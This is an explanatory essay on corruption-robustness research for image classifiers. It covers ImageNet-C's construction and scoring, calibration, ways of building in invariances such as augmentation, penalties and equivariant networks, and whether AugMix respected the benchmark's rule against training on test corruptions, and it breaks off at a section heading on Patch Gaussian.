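# Encoding Known Invariances or Teaching to the Test in Robustness Research

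## What is distribution shift, and how do corruption benchmarks test for it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a photograph, such as "bus" or "bicycle", usually with a confidence score. Developers train one by adjusting a neural network until its answers match the labels on many example photographs. Suppose all those photographs were taken on clear days, and the classifier then runs on a roadside camera on a foggy morning. A person would still recognise the buses, but the fog changes the pixels by lowering contrast, softening edges and making distant colours greyer. The training examples included nothing like this, so the classifier may mislabel a bus.

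Researchers call a model robust if it withstands changes of this kind. They usually train the model on altered pictures to make it robust, then test it on a benchmark of altered pictures. Because the training and the test are so alike, researchers disagree about what a good score means.

### Shift, corruption and invariance

The fog is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data that developers trained a model on and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how probable each combination of input and label is. In the notation of *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), inputs X and labels Y follow P_tr(X, Y) in training and P_te(X, Y) in testing, and a shift is any case where the two differ. No method could handle every shift this definition covers, because no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training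 data. Robustness research therefore always relies on assumptions about which shifts to expect and how large they will be.

Fog changes the input images but not the rule for labelling them. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained by day and deployed at night. Other shifts affect the labels, as when a new kind of vehicle appears on the road or a regulator redefines an old one. Under the framework in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), an ordinary image classifier should keep answering when only the look of the inputs has changed, but decline when it meets an object from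 a class it has never learned.

A *corruption* is a low-level change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves its correct label unchanged. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) describes corruptions as acting on colours, textures or geometry, and as "typically free of high-level semantics". The qualifier "typically" is needed because thick enough fog hides an object completely, and the label is then correct only because someone knows what the original image showed.

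*Invariance* is the property that a model's output stays the same when its input is transformed in a given way. If f is the classifier, x an image and t the transformation, then f is invariant to t when

f(t(x)) = f(x).

A classifier that answers "bus" to every picture is invariant to fog and to every other change in the image, but it is useless. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the benchmark ImageNet-C, therefore distinguishes two quantities. Corruption robustness is the probability that the answer on a corrupted image is correct, averaged over corruptions. Perturbation robustness is the probability that the answer on a slightly altered image matches the answer on the original, whether or not either is right. ImageNet-C measures corruption robustness, so invariance helps only to the extent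 that the classifier was right on the clean picture.

Developers usually pursue invariance through *data augmentation*, which means training on transformed copies of the training examples. A developer writes a function t, such as a random change of brightness, applies it to each photograph and keeps the original label. Training then penalises the network whenever it labels a dimmed bus as something else. The developer, not the data, supplies the knowledge that a dimmed bus is still a bus. Augmentation remains common practice. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, lists it as a dominant direction in the field.

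The last of these terms is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the training data. A picture of a dinosaur is plainly OOD for a classifier trained on only ten classes of animals and vehicles, but a photograph degraded step by step has no obvious point at which it becomes OOD, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) illustrates. The same paper suggests calling a set of images OOD once the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold that the user picks. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, instead split the term into four types. Corrupted photographs fit best under the type they call transformed distributions. They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

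### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and a validation set that developers hold back to check their models. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, grouped into four families, to the validation images.

| Family | Corruption types | Where such damage comes from |
|---|---|---|
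| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a camera that moves or closes in fast |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of small images, lossy compression |

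Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 distinct corruptions. Software generates all of them. For fog, for instance, the diamond-square algorithm creates a different random cloud-like texture for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide versions with smaller images. The most used, CIFAR-10-C, applies the same 75 corruptions to the test set of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes.

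Simulating fog allows a controlled comparison. The foggy bus and the clear bus are the same photograph with the same label, so any extra errors must come from the fog. In real fog, drivers also switch on their headlights and cyclists stay at home, so datasets of naturally degraded photographs mix corruption with changes in content, as Mintun and colleagues note. However, a good result on simulated fog is, strictly, a result about the output of one algorithm.

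Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that better performance on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because its corruptions are diverse and numerous. They also discouraged training on the 15 corruptions.

Scoring starts from the error rate, the share of images that a model labels wrongly. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

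CE(c) = (E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)) ÷ (A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)).

Here is the calculation for fog, with invented numbers.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error (%) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet's error (%) | 65 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 400 |

The model's corruption error for fog is 250 ÷ 400, or 62.5%, which means it makes five errors for every eight of AlexNet's. Papers usually report the *mean corruption error* (mCE), which is the average of this figure over all 15 corruption types. A lower mCE is better. For CIFAR-10-C, papers average the plain error rates without dividing by AlexNet's.

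A model that is better on clear photographs will tend to have a lower mCE even if fog hurts it just as much as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images. If the invented model errs on 20% of clean images and AlexNet on 40%, the sums shrink to 150 and 200, and the relative figure for fog is 75%, a smaller lead over AlexNet than the original 62.5%. Because the mCE is an average, it also doesn't show which corruptions a model has improved on. A 30-point drop in corruption error on fog alone lowers the mCE by 2 points, and so does a 2-point drop on every type.

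### Calibration

A camera system that cannot read a foggy scene does less harm if its confidence drops along with its accuracy, because a person or another sensor can then take over. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every confidence level p,

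P(predicted label is correct | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test set has enough predictions at each exact value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The *calibration error* is the average gap. In its absolute version, the expected calibration error or ECE, each bin counts in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

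ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Take 100 invented predictions in three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 20 | 55% | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 points. The model is overconfident in every bin, and the middle bin contributes most of the error. Some papers instead report a root-mean-square (RMS) version, which squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a widely used augmentation method, does this. For the same table, the RMS figure is √85, about 9.2 points, because squaring gives the large gap more weight. Papers also differ in how they bin predictions. Guo and colleagues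 divide the confidence range into 15 equal intervals, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions into each bin. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore comparable only when the papers use the same version and the same binning.

Accuracy and calibration can vary independently. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by one fitted number, changes the model's confidence in every prediction but not its top-ranked label, so accuracy stays the same. A classifier that guesses at random among ten labels, with about 10% confidence each time, is approximately calibrated because it is right about 10% of the time.

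### Two readings of a better score

Suppose a team adds a new augmentation and its mCE drops by ten points. The augmentation may have taught the network that changes in lighting or lens blur don't change what an object is. If so, the network should also do better in a dust storm, which ImageNet-C does not contain. Or the augmented pictures may merely look like the test pictures, in which case the new network will do no better in a dust storm than the old one. The likeness need not come from copying the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues point out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur.

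The second possibility is *teaching to the test*, which means preparing pupils for a test's own items, or near copies of them, instead of teaching the wider ability that the items sample. In *Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001), James Popham, a professor of education, illustrates the problem for schoolteachers with a vocabulary test of 25 words from a list of 500. A pupil who gets 60% right probably knows about 60% of the list. If the teacher has drilled the class on those 25 words, the score no longer indicates how many of the 500 the pupil knows. Popham adds that nobody can tell from a jump in scores alone which kind of teaching took place.

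ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions correspond closely to the 25 words on the test. But the benchmark is at a disadvantage because the school district has a written list of 500 words, while nobody has a list of all the ways an image can go wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich used their judgement to pick corruptions that cameras often meet, so even a score obtained without teaching to the test has no exact population to generalise to.

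The same dispute arises in other parts of machine learning. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training language models on the test data, which is widely condemned, from using knowledge of the test *task* during training. They regard the second practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it makes scores hard to compare. In robotics, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) similarly audits tests of robot arms and covers several faults, including scores that partly reflect how close the training data are to the test data.

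People who rely on a model need to know how it will behave under conditions its developers overlooked. An *anticipated shift* is one the developers had in mind when they trained or tuned the model, and an *unanticipated shift* is one they did not. Whether a shift is OOD depends instead on the training data, so a shift can be both OOD and anticipated. For example, a team may keep every foggy image out of its training set but still choose its augmentations with fog in mind. The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C are therefore hardly unanticipated for anyone who has tuned a model to do well on that benchmark since 2019. A newer benchmark with dissimilar corruptions, such as ImageNet-C-bar from 2021, can test for unanticipated shift only until developers start tuning for it too.

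Confidence estimates raise the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues fit the temperature in temperature scaling on held-out images, which they assume come from the same distribution as the test images. That assumption fails if the held-out images are clear and the test images are foggy. Developers can fit the temperature on foggy images instead, but only if they anticipate fog.

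## When is a known invariance legitimate prior knowledge?

A training set fixes the right answers only for the pictures in it. Infinitely many functions fit those pictures but give different answers for new ones, so a learner that generalises must favour some functions for reasons outside the data. Convolutional networks, a long-standing design for image classifiers, have one such preference built in: they process a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the frame. Cohen and Welling explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) that this works because, in most perception tasks, shifting a picture leaves its label and its probability roughly unchanged. Few researchers would call this preference cheating, even when the test includes off-centre objects.

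The case for building in other invariances is the same. A dimmed bus is still a bus, but a network would need many photographs to learn this on its own. Van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* that a training example changes an ordinary model's predictions only in a small region around that example, whereas it changes an invariant model's predictions for every transformed version of the example too. But the transformation must leave the label unchanged, and that is harder to guarantee than it looks.

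### Three ways to encode an invariance

With data augmentation, the training program usually applies a new random transformation to each picture at each step. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) that this minimises the loss averaged over all the transformed versions of each picture. Augmentation needs only a function that transforms images, so it can be used with any transformation a developer can program, including fog. But it does not guarantee invariance. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that networks trained on shifted pictures remain highly sensitive to shifts of a single pixel. Van der Wilk and colleagues also object that transformed copies are not real observations, and that a Bayesian model that counts them as such may become overconfident.

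A second method penalises changes in the output directly. Patrice Simard and colleagues proposed it in 1992 under the name tangent propagation. Let t_a be a rotation by angle a. The derivative of f(t_a(x)) with respect to a, taken at a = 0, measures how fast the output starts to change as the picture starts to turn. In its simplest form, training then minimises

ordinary loss + λ × (derivative of f(t_a(x)) at a = 0)²,

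where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the derivative describes only the beginning of the movement, the penalty constrains small rotations and leaves large ones alone. AugMix contains a modern relative, a term that penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for a picture and for two augmented versions of it.

The third method is architecture. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image and records how well it matches at each position. If the image shifts, the map of matches shifts with it, unchanged except at the edges. This property is called *equivariance*, and invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change at all. Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, so Cohen and Welling apply each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. A quarter turn of the image then only rotates and reorders the resulting maps.

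They tested this on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. A conventional seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits, and the equivariant network, with about the same number of parameters, misclassified 2.28%. A third version, which discarded orientation after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. Its later layers no longer had the information needed to detect whether the parts of a digit were at the right angle to one another. An invariance that is correct for the final answer can therefore reduce accuracy if the designer imposes it too early.

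Building an invariance into the architecture gives the strongest guarantee but covers the fewest transformations. Cohen and Welling's construction requires a *group*, a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another in the set and each has an inverse. Quarter turns form a group, but fog has no inverse because no operation restores the detail it removes. For most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, developers must therefore rely on augmentation and penalties.

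### Why averaging over a symmetry helps

Chen and colleagues put the benefit of augmentation into mathematics. Take a group G of transformations, such as the pair "leave alone" and "mirror left to right". The *orbit* of a picture x is the set of all its transformed versions gx. For any function f of the picture, for example a classifier's loss on it, the orbit average is

f̄(x) = average of f(gx) over all g in G.

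Now assume that G preserves the data distribution, so that a mirrored street scene is exactly as likely to turn up as the original. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and the variance of f splits in two:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + average over X of Var_g f(gX).

The last term is the variance within orbits, or how much f varies when only the transformation changes. It cannot be negative, so f̄ never varies more than f. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates the result by saying that augmentation removes the variance within orbits and leaves the variance that comes from real differences between pictures.

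Suppose, as a small example, that the world contains four equally likely pictures and that some half-trained classifier has the following losses on them.

| Picture | Loss f | Orbit average f̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Bus facing left | 2 | 4 |
| Bus facing right | 6 | 4 |
| Bicycle facing left | 1 | 2 |
| Bicycle facing right | 3 | 2 |

Both columns have a mean of 3. The variance of f is (1 + 9 + 4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 3.5, while that of f̄ is 1. The difference of 2.5 is the average within-orbit variance, which is 4 for the bus and 1 for the bicycle. A developer who estimates the classifier's mean loss from n random photographs gets a variance of 3.5/n without mirroring and 1/n with it, so mirroring reduces the variance as much as using 3.5 times as many photographs would.

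Chen and colleagues checked the theory on a simulated problem with 100 unknown means and one noisy measurement of each, where the list of means is the same forwards and backwards. Averaging each measurement with the one at the mirrored position cut the mean squared error from about 1 to about 0.5, as expected from averaging two equally noisy measurements of the same mean. They also found that training with flips and crops improved a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The improvement was larger when they halved the training set, which fits the idea that augmentation compensates for missing data.

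Exact symmetry is rare in photographs. Chen and colleagues show that when a symmetry is only approximate, averaging still lowers the variance but adds a bias that grows with the distance between the original and transformed distributions. In the mirror-twin problem, suppose the two twins' true means differ by d, and the developer has n measurements of each, all with variance 1. Using only the right twin's measurements gives a squared error of 1/n. Averaging the two gives 1/(2n) + d²/4, which is smaller only if d² is below 2/n. With one measurement of each, averaging helps as long as d is below about 1.41. With 100 measurements of each, the limit falls to about 0.14. A slightly false invariance can therefore reduce error when data are scarce but increase it when data are plentiful.

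This helps to explain why building rotations into a network can improve accuracy even on a dataset with no real rotational symmetry. The objects in CIFAR-10 usually stand upright, yet when Cohen and Welling built quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network, its error on the dataset fell from 9.45% to 6.46%. With flips and small shifts added to the training data, the error fell by less, from 5.61% to 4.94%.

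The variance theorem does not apply to corruptions. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude noise from the transformations they study, because adding noise to pictures cannot leave their distribution exactly the same. Fog also changes the distribution, since a foggy street is less likely than a clear one in a dataset of clear days. A developer who augments with fog is relying on a weaker premise, that the label stays the same even though the distribution changes. The premise is reasonable, and the change is deliberate, because the developer wants the network to work on pictures that the training set lacks. But no theorem guarantees that augmenting with fog will improve results on the original distribution, and how much it helps on a third distribution has to be tested by experiment.

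### Learning the invariance from the training data

So far the developer has supplied the invariance, and a developer who has read the benchmark paper may supply the ones that raise scores on that benchmark. Some methods instead infer invariances from the training examples. These methods need more than the ordinary training loss, because an invariance is a constraint, and a constrained model never fits the training data better than the same model without the constraint, even when it will do better on new data.

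Van der Wilk and colleagues replace the training loss with the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels when averaged over all the functions it considered possible beforehand. If the labels come in chunks y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, this probability factors into

p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor measures how well the model predicts a new chunk after seeing the earlier ones, so the product measures generalisation using only training data. They illustrate this with a function of two coordinates whose value stays the same when the coordinates are swapped. A model without this symmetry that has learned one half of the plane can predict almost nothing about the other half. A model with the symmetry predicts the other half confidently and correctly, so its marginal likelihood is much higher. If the symmetry were false, those confident predictions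 would be wrong and the marginal likelihood would be low. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, discussed below, explains this preference for the correct symmetry as a preference for simplicity, since an invariant model needs only one fit for a picture and its transformed copy, while another model needs two.

On ordinary MNIST digits, Van der Wilk and colleagues' baseline model had an error rate of 2.15%. Letting it learn a range of rotations barely helped (2.08%), but letting it learn stretches, shears and shifts as well brought the error down to 1.35%. The added transformations thus helped more than rotation, the one that comes first to mind. On fully rotated digits, models with a fixed, hand-chosen rotation range beat those that had to learn it. The researchers attribute this to the optimisation, because the marginal likelihood was still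 highest for the best model.

They worked with Gaussian processes, statistical models that define a probability distribution over functions. Good approximations to the marginal likelihood exist for these models. For neural networks, *Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (2021) described accurate approximation as an open problem and computed the marginal likelihood only for the final layer. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) then proposed an approximation for deep networks.

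Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, took a simpler route with a method called Augerino. It gives each kind of transformation an adjustable range, for instance rotations of up to θ degrees either way, and trains θ together with the network's weights. The loss is

average loss on transformed pictures + λ × R(θ),

where R falls as the range widens, so that training slightly favours more invariance. While the transformations are harmless, the first term hardly changes with θ and the small reward pushes the range outwards. Once they start to turn one class into another, the first term rises steeply and the range stops growing. The value of λ matters little for this reason.

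Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on tasks where they knew how much rotation invariance was right. In one, the label depended on which of two video-game characters a picture showed and whether it was upright or upside down, with tilts of up to 45 degrees. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees. In another, the label was the angle of a rotated face, so any rotation invariance would ruin the task, and the range shrank to almost zero (0.003 radians). A network with full rotation invariance built into its architecture failed both tasks. On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.81% accuracy, against 92.64% for the usual hand-picked augmentations and 90.60% for none. A version that used less computation, with one transformed copy per picture instead of four, reached only 92.22%.

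The marginal likelihood and Augerino are attractive for robustness research because neither needs a validation set or a benchmark. Other automatic methods search for the augmentations that give the best score on held-out images, and if those images resemble the benchmark, the choice of augmentations can reflect knowledge of the test. Benton and colleagues also used Augerino to learn ranges for brightness and contrast from the training images of an ordinary photograph dataset. Brightness and contrast changes are both among ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 89.7%, and the network became insensitive to noticeable changes in either. A developer can therefore arrive at an invariance that the benchmark rewards without having tuned on the benchmark.

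People still choose which transformations Augerino can use, however, and that choice can reflect knowledge of a test. Augerino can learn the right amount of rotation only if someone has included rotation among the options. The training data also limit what it can learn. A set of handwritten digits with sixes but no nines would provide no evidence against turning a six upside down. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out that Augerino also applies the same range of transformations to every class, although what suits one class may not suit another. For example, a half turn leaves an 8 recognizable but makes a 6 look like a 9.

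### When the transformation changes the answer

Whether a transformation preserves the label can depend on its size. A 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6, but at some point before 180 degrees it becomes a 9. Van der Wilk and colleagues therefore distinguish strict invariance, where the output never changes, from *insensitivity*, where a random transformation from the permitted range rarely changes the output much. Most augmentation aims for insensitivity, and the developer has to choose the range.

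Colour is riskier because the damage depends on the class. A recoloured bus is still a bus, but plumage helps to tell bird species apart. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture of a bird that a colour-swapping augmentation may have moved into a different class. They call this *manifold intrusion*, a term from a 2019 paper by Hongyu Guo, Yongyi Mao and Richong Zhang. The "manifold" is the region of image space that real pictures of a class occupy. An augmented picture intrudes when it lands in another class's region but keeps its old label, so the network trains on a wrong label. Manifold intrusion may also explain why more augmentation can increase error. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, error on CIFAR-10-C was 13.3%, against 11.2% for AugMix alone.

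A network can also learn to ignore too much when no one has built in an invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can be run backwards to produce a picture from its outputs, with accuracy similar to that of common networks of the time. Only 1,000 of its output numbers, one per class, determine the answer. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from a second, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A search-based version of the attack found the same weakness in a conventional network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault largely to the standard training loss, which doesn't encourage a network to use every feature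 that matters once a few are enough to predict the label.

Training for robustness can make this worse. One common method trains a network to keep its answer under every pixel change up to a fixed size. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that such networks are more likely than undefended ones to keep their answer when a change of that size alters what the picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 paper that Florian Tramèr co-wrote, refers to this conflict in its title.

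The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it matters. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation leave it recognisable, while a fourth change with the same maximum alteration to any pixel turns it into a picture of another class. A classifier that is stable under all changes of that size must get the fourth picture wrong. The paper proposes measuring direction as well as size. For each picture, it uses training images from other classes to find the directions in which the label would eventually change. It rates a change by how far it goes in any of those directions, relative to the distance at which the label flips. Under this measure, large amounts of noise, blur and compression on ImageNet counted as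 safe, while changes that alter the label were excluded. This result supports treating such corruptions as label-preserving, and the measure gives developers a way to check an augmentation against their own classes before they train on it.

### If the system will meet fog

An engineer building a camera for a foggy road is right to train its network on fog, and has little reason to worry about whether this is fair. Buses remain recognisable in moderate fog, the camera will certainly be used in it, and a network trained without it will make avoidable mistakes. Leaving fog out of training to keep a benchmark "unseen" would make the product worse for the sake of a cleaner experiment.

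The engineer can then claim robustness to fog, and perhaps only to fog like that in the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Igor Vasiljevic and co-authors in which networks trained on some kinds of blur could fail on other kinds, and even on the same kind with different settings. They also cite a 2018 study by Robert Geirhos and co-authors that found similar failures with other image distortions. So the engineer should vary the density and texture of the training fog, include real fog where possible, and test on foggy photographs left out of training. A good score on that test supports using the camera in fog, but it is not evidence about dust, snow or a dirty lens.

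## What did the benchmark's rules forbid, and did new methods obey them?

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote the rules of ImageNet-C in response to experiments on how well training on one distortion carries over to another.

### Training on one distortion at a time

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) trained VGG-16, a standard network that had already learned from sharp ImageNet photographs, for three more passes through the data with blur added. The blur simulated a badly focused lens, a shaking camera and steady sideways motion. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked answers.

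| Extra training on | Sharp images | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Sideways motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp images and strong defocus | 91.0% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp images and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training on a mix of sharp and defocused images raised accuracy on camera shake by more than ten points but lowered it slightly on sideways motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while sideways motion removes it in only one. The network failed badly only when trained on strong defocus alone, and then it failed on sharp photographs too. The study concluded that there is "a fair amount of generalization" between types and degrees of blur, though later papers cite it as evidence for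 the harsher conclusion that networks memorise the particular blur they train on.

The results for noise were much worse. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions. Every network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within fixed limits. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look very similar to people.

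Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two noises. Both networks learned their eight distortions well but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The researchers concluded that nobody can train on every possible distortion, since the number is unlimited.

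### The ImageNet-C protocol

Hendrycks and Dietterich set out their rules in a passage headed "Preserving Metric Validity". They advise against training on the test corruptions, citing the blur study and an early version of the noise study. Their stated goal is to measure robustness to *novel* corruptions, which people handle well. For example, someone who has never seen a particular Instagram filter still recognises what is in the photograph.

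Under the protocol, researchers may train on the ImageNet training set and any other training sets. They should avoid training on the benchmark's own corruptions, and must say so clearly if they do. They may use other distortions, such as uniform noise, as well as the usual cropping and mirroring. The companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's answers stay stable from one slightly altered frame to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich concede that cropping overlaps with translation, one of the changes in ImageNet-P, so the rules allowed some overlap between training and test from the start.

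The wording also varies in strictness. In describing the benchmark's design, the same researchers write that networks should not train on ImageNet-C corruptions. In the protocol, they only discourage the practice, but they require teams to disclose it. A team that trains on Gaussian noise and reports it therefore goes against the advice but meets the protocol's requirement.

Developers still need some way to choose settings, such as how strong an augmentation should be. For this purpose Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one for each family in the benchmark:

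| Family | Extra corruption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Speckle noise | Random noise that tends to be larger on brighter pixels |
| Blur | Gaussian blur | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours |
| Weather | Spatter | Rain or mud covers parts of the lens |
| Digital | Saturate | Colours become stronger or weaker |

The benchmark paper warns that fitting models directly to the 15 test corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. But the extra corruptions are useful for choosing settings because they resemble the test corruptions, so a developer who trains on them gets much of the benefit of training on the test corruptions.

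### How AugMix works

Later in 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues published AugMix, a method meant to do well on the benchmark within these rules. They took the failures on blur and noise to mean that networks memorise a fixed set of augmentations, so they designed AugMix to rarely produce the same picture twice. For each training photograph, the program does the following:

1. It builds three chains of simple operations, such as rotating the picture or shifting it sideways. Each chain has one, two or three randomly chosen operations. Where an operation can be weak or strong, its strength is random too, so that one rotation may be 2 degrees and the next 15.
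2. It applies each chain to the original photograph, which gives three altered pictures.
3. It draws three random weights that add up to 1, from a *Dirichlet distribution*, and blends the altered pictures pixel by pixel in those proportions. At the default setting, every possible split is equally likely.
4. It draws a number m between 0 and 1 from a *Beta distribution*, which at the default setting makes all values equally likely. The final picture is m parts original and 1 − m parts blend.

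If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4, the final picture is 40% original photograph, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of operations can make a bus unrecognisable, but a blend of short chains adds variety and stays closer to the original.

The program makes two such pictures from each photograph, and the training loss then penalises the network for treating the three versions differently. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the network's predicted probabilities for the original and the two augmented pictures, and let M be their average. The penalty is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*,

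JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)],

where KL(p‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over all classes of p × log(p ÷ M). It is zero when p equals M and grows as the two move apart. Training minimises

ordinary loss on the original + λ × JS.

A network with only two classes, bus and bicycle, might give "bus" a probability of 0.9 on the original photograph and 0.8 and 0.4 on the augmented versions. The average is 0.7, and the penalty for disagreement is about 0.11, using natural logarithms. If all three probabilities were 0.7, the penalty would be zero. Training uses the correct label only in the ordinary loss on the original photograph, and it uses the augmented versions only in the penalty.

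Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best-performing combination of augmentations. They removed five because of possible overlap with ImageNet-C: contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. They added no noise or blur, and they describe the remaining operations as disjoint from the 15 test corruptions.

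### What AugMix gained

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of the widely used ResNet-50 network from 80.6% to 68.4%. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error of four different networks fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, while Mixup, the next-best method in that comparison, reached 23.5%. These networks misclassify about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images with or without AugMix, so the additional error due to corruption fell from about 24 points to about 7. AugMix also improved calibration.

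Hendrycks and colleagues then added the parts of the method one at a time, using a single network on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per picture | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Blended chains, without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

Random chains alone account for almost ten of the nearly sixteen points gained. AutoAugment's searched combinations, with the overlapping operations removed, reached only 23.9% on the same network. This supports the idea that variety matters more than finding the best fixed combination.

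The gains on ImageNet-C cover all 15 corruptions but are uneven. Corruption error fell most on contrast (from 79% to 58%), then on motion blur (from 84% to 66%), while fog improved by only eight points. The contrast gain counts against a simple overlap of operations, since the contrast operation was one of those removed. But Mintun and colleagues observed that blending shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, which weakens the claim that the sets are disjoint. No single operation in the list is a blur. The likeness arises only when the program combines operations, so removing individual ones could not have prevented it.

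### Changing the noise in Patch Gaussian

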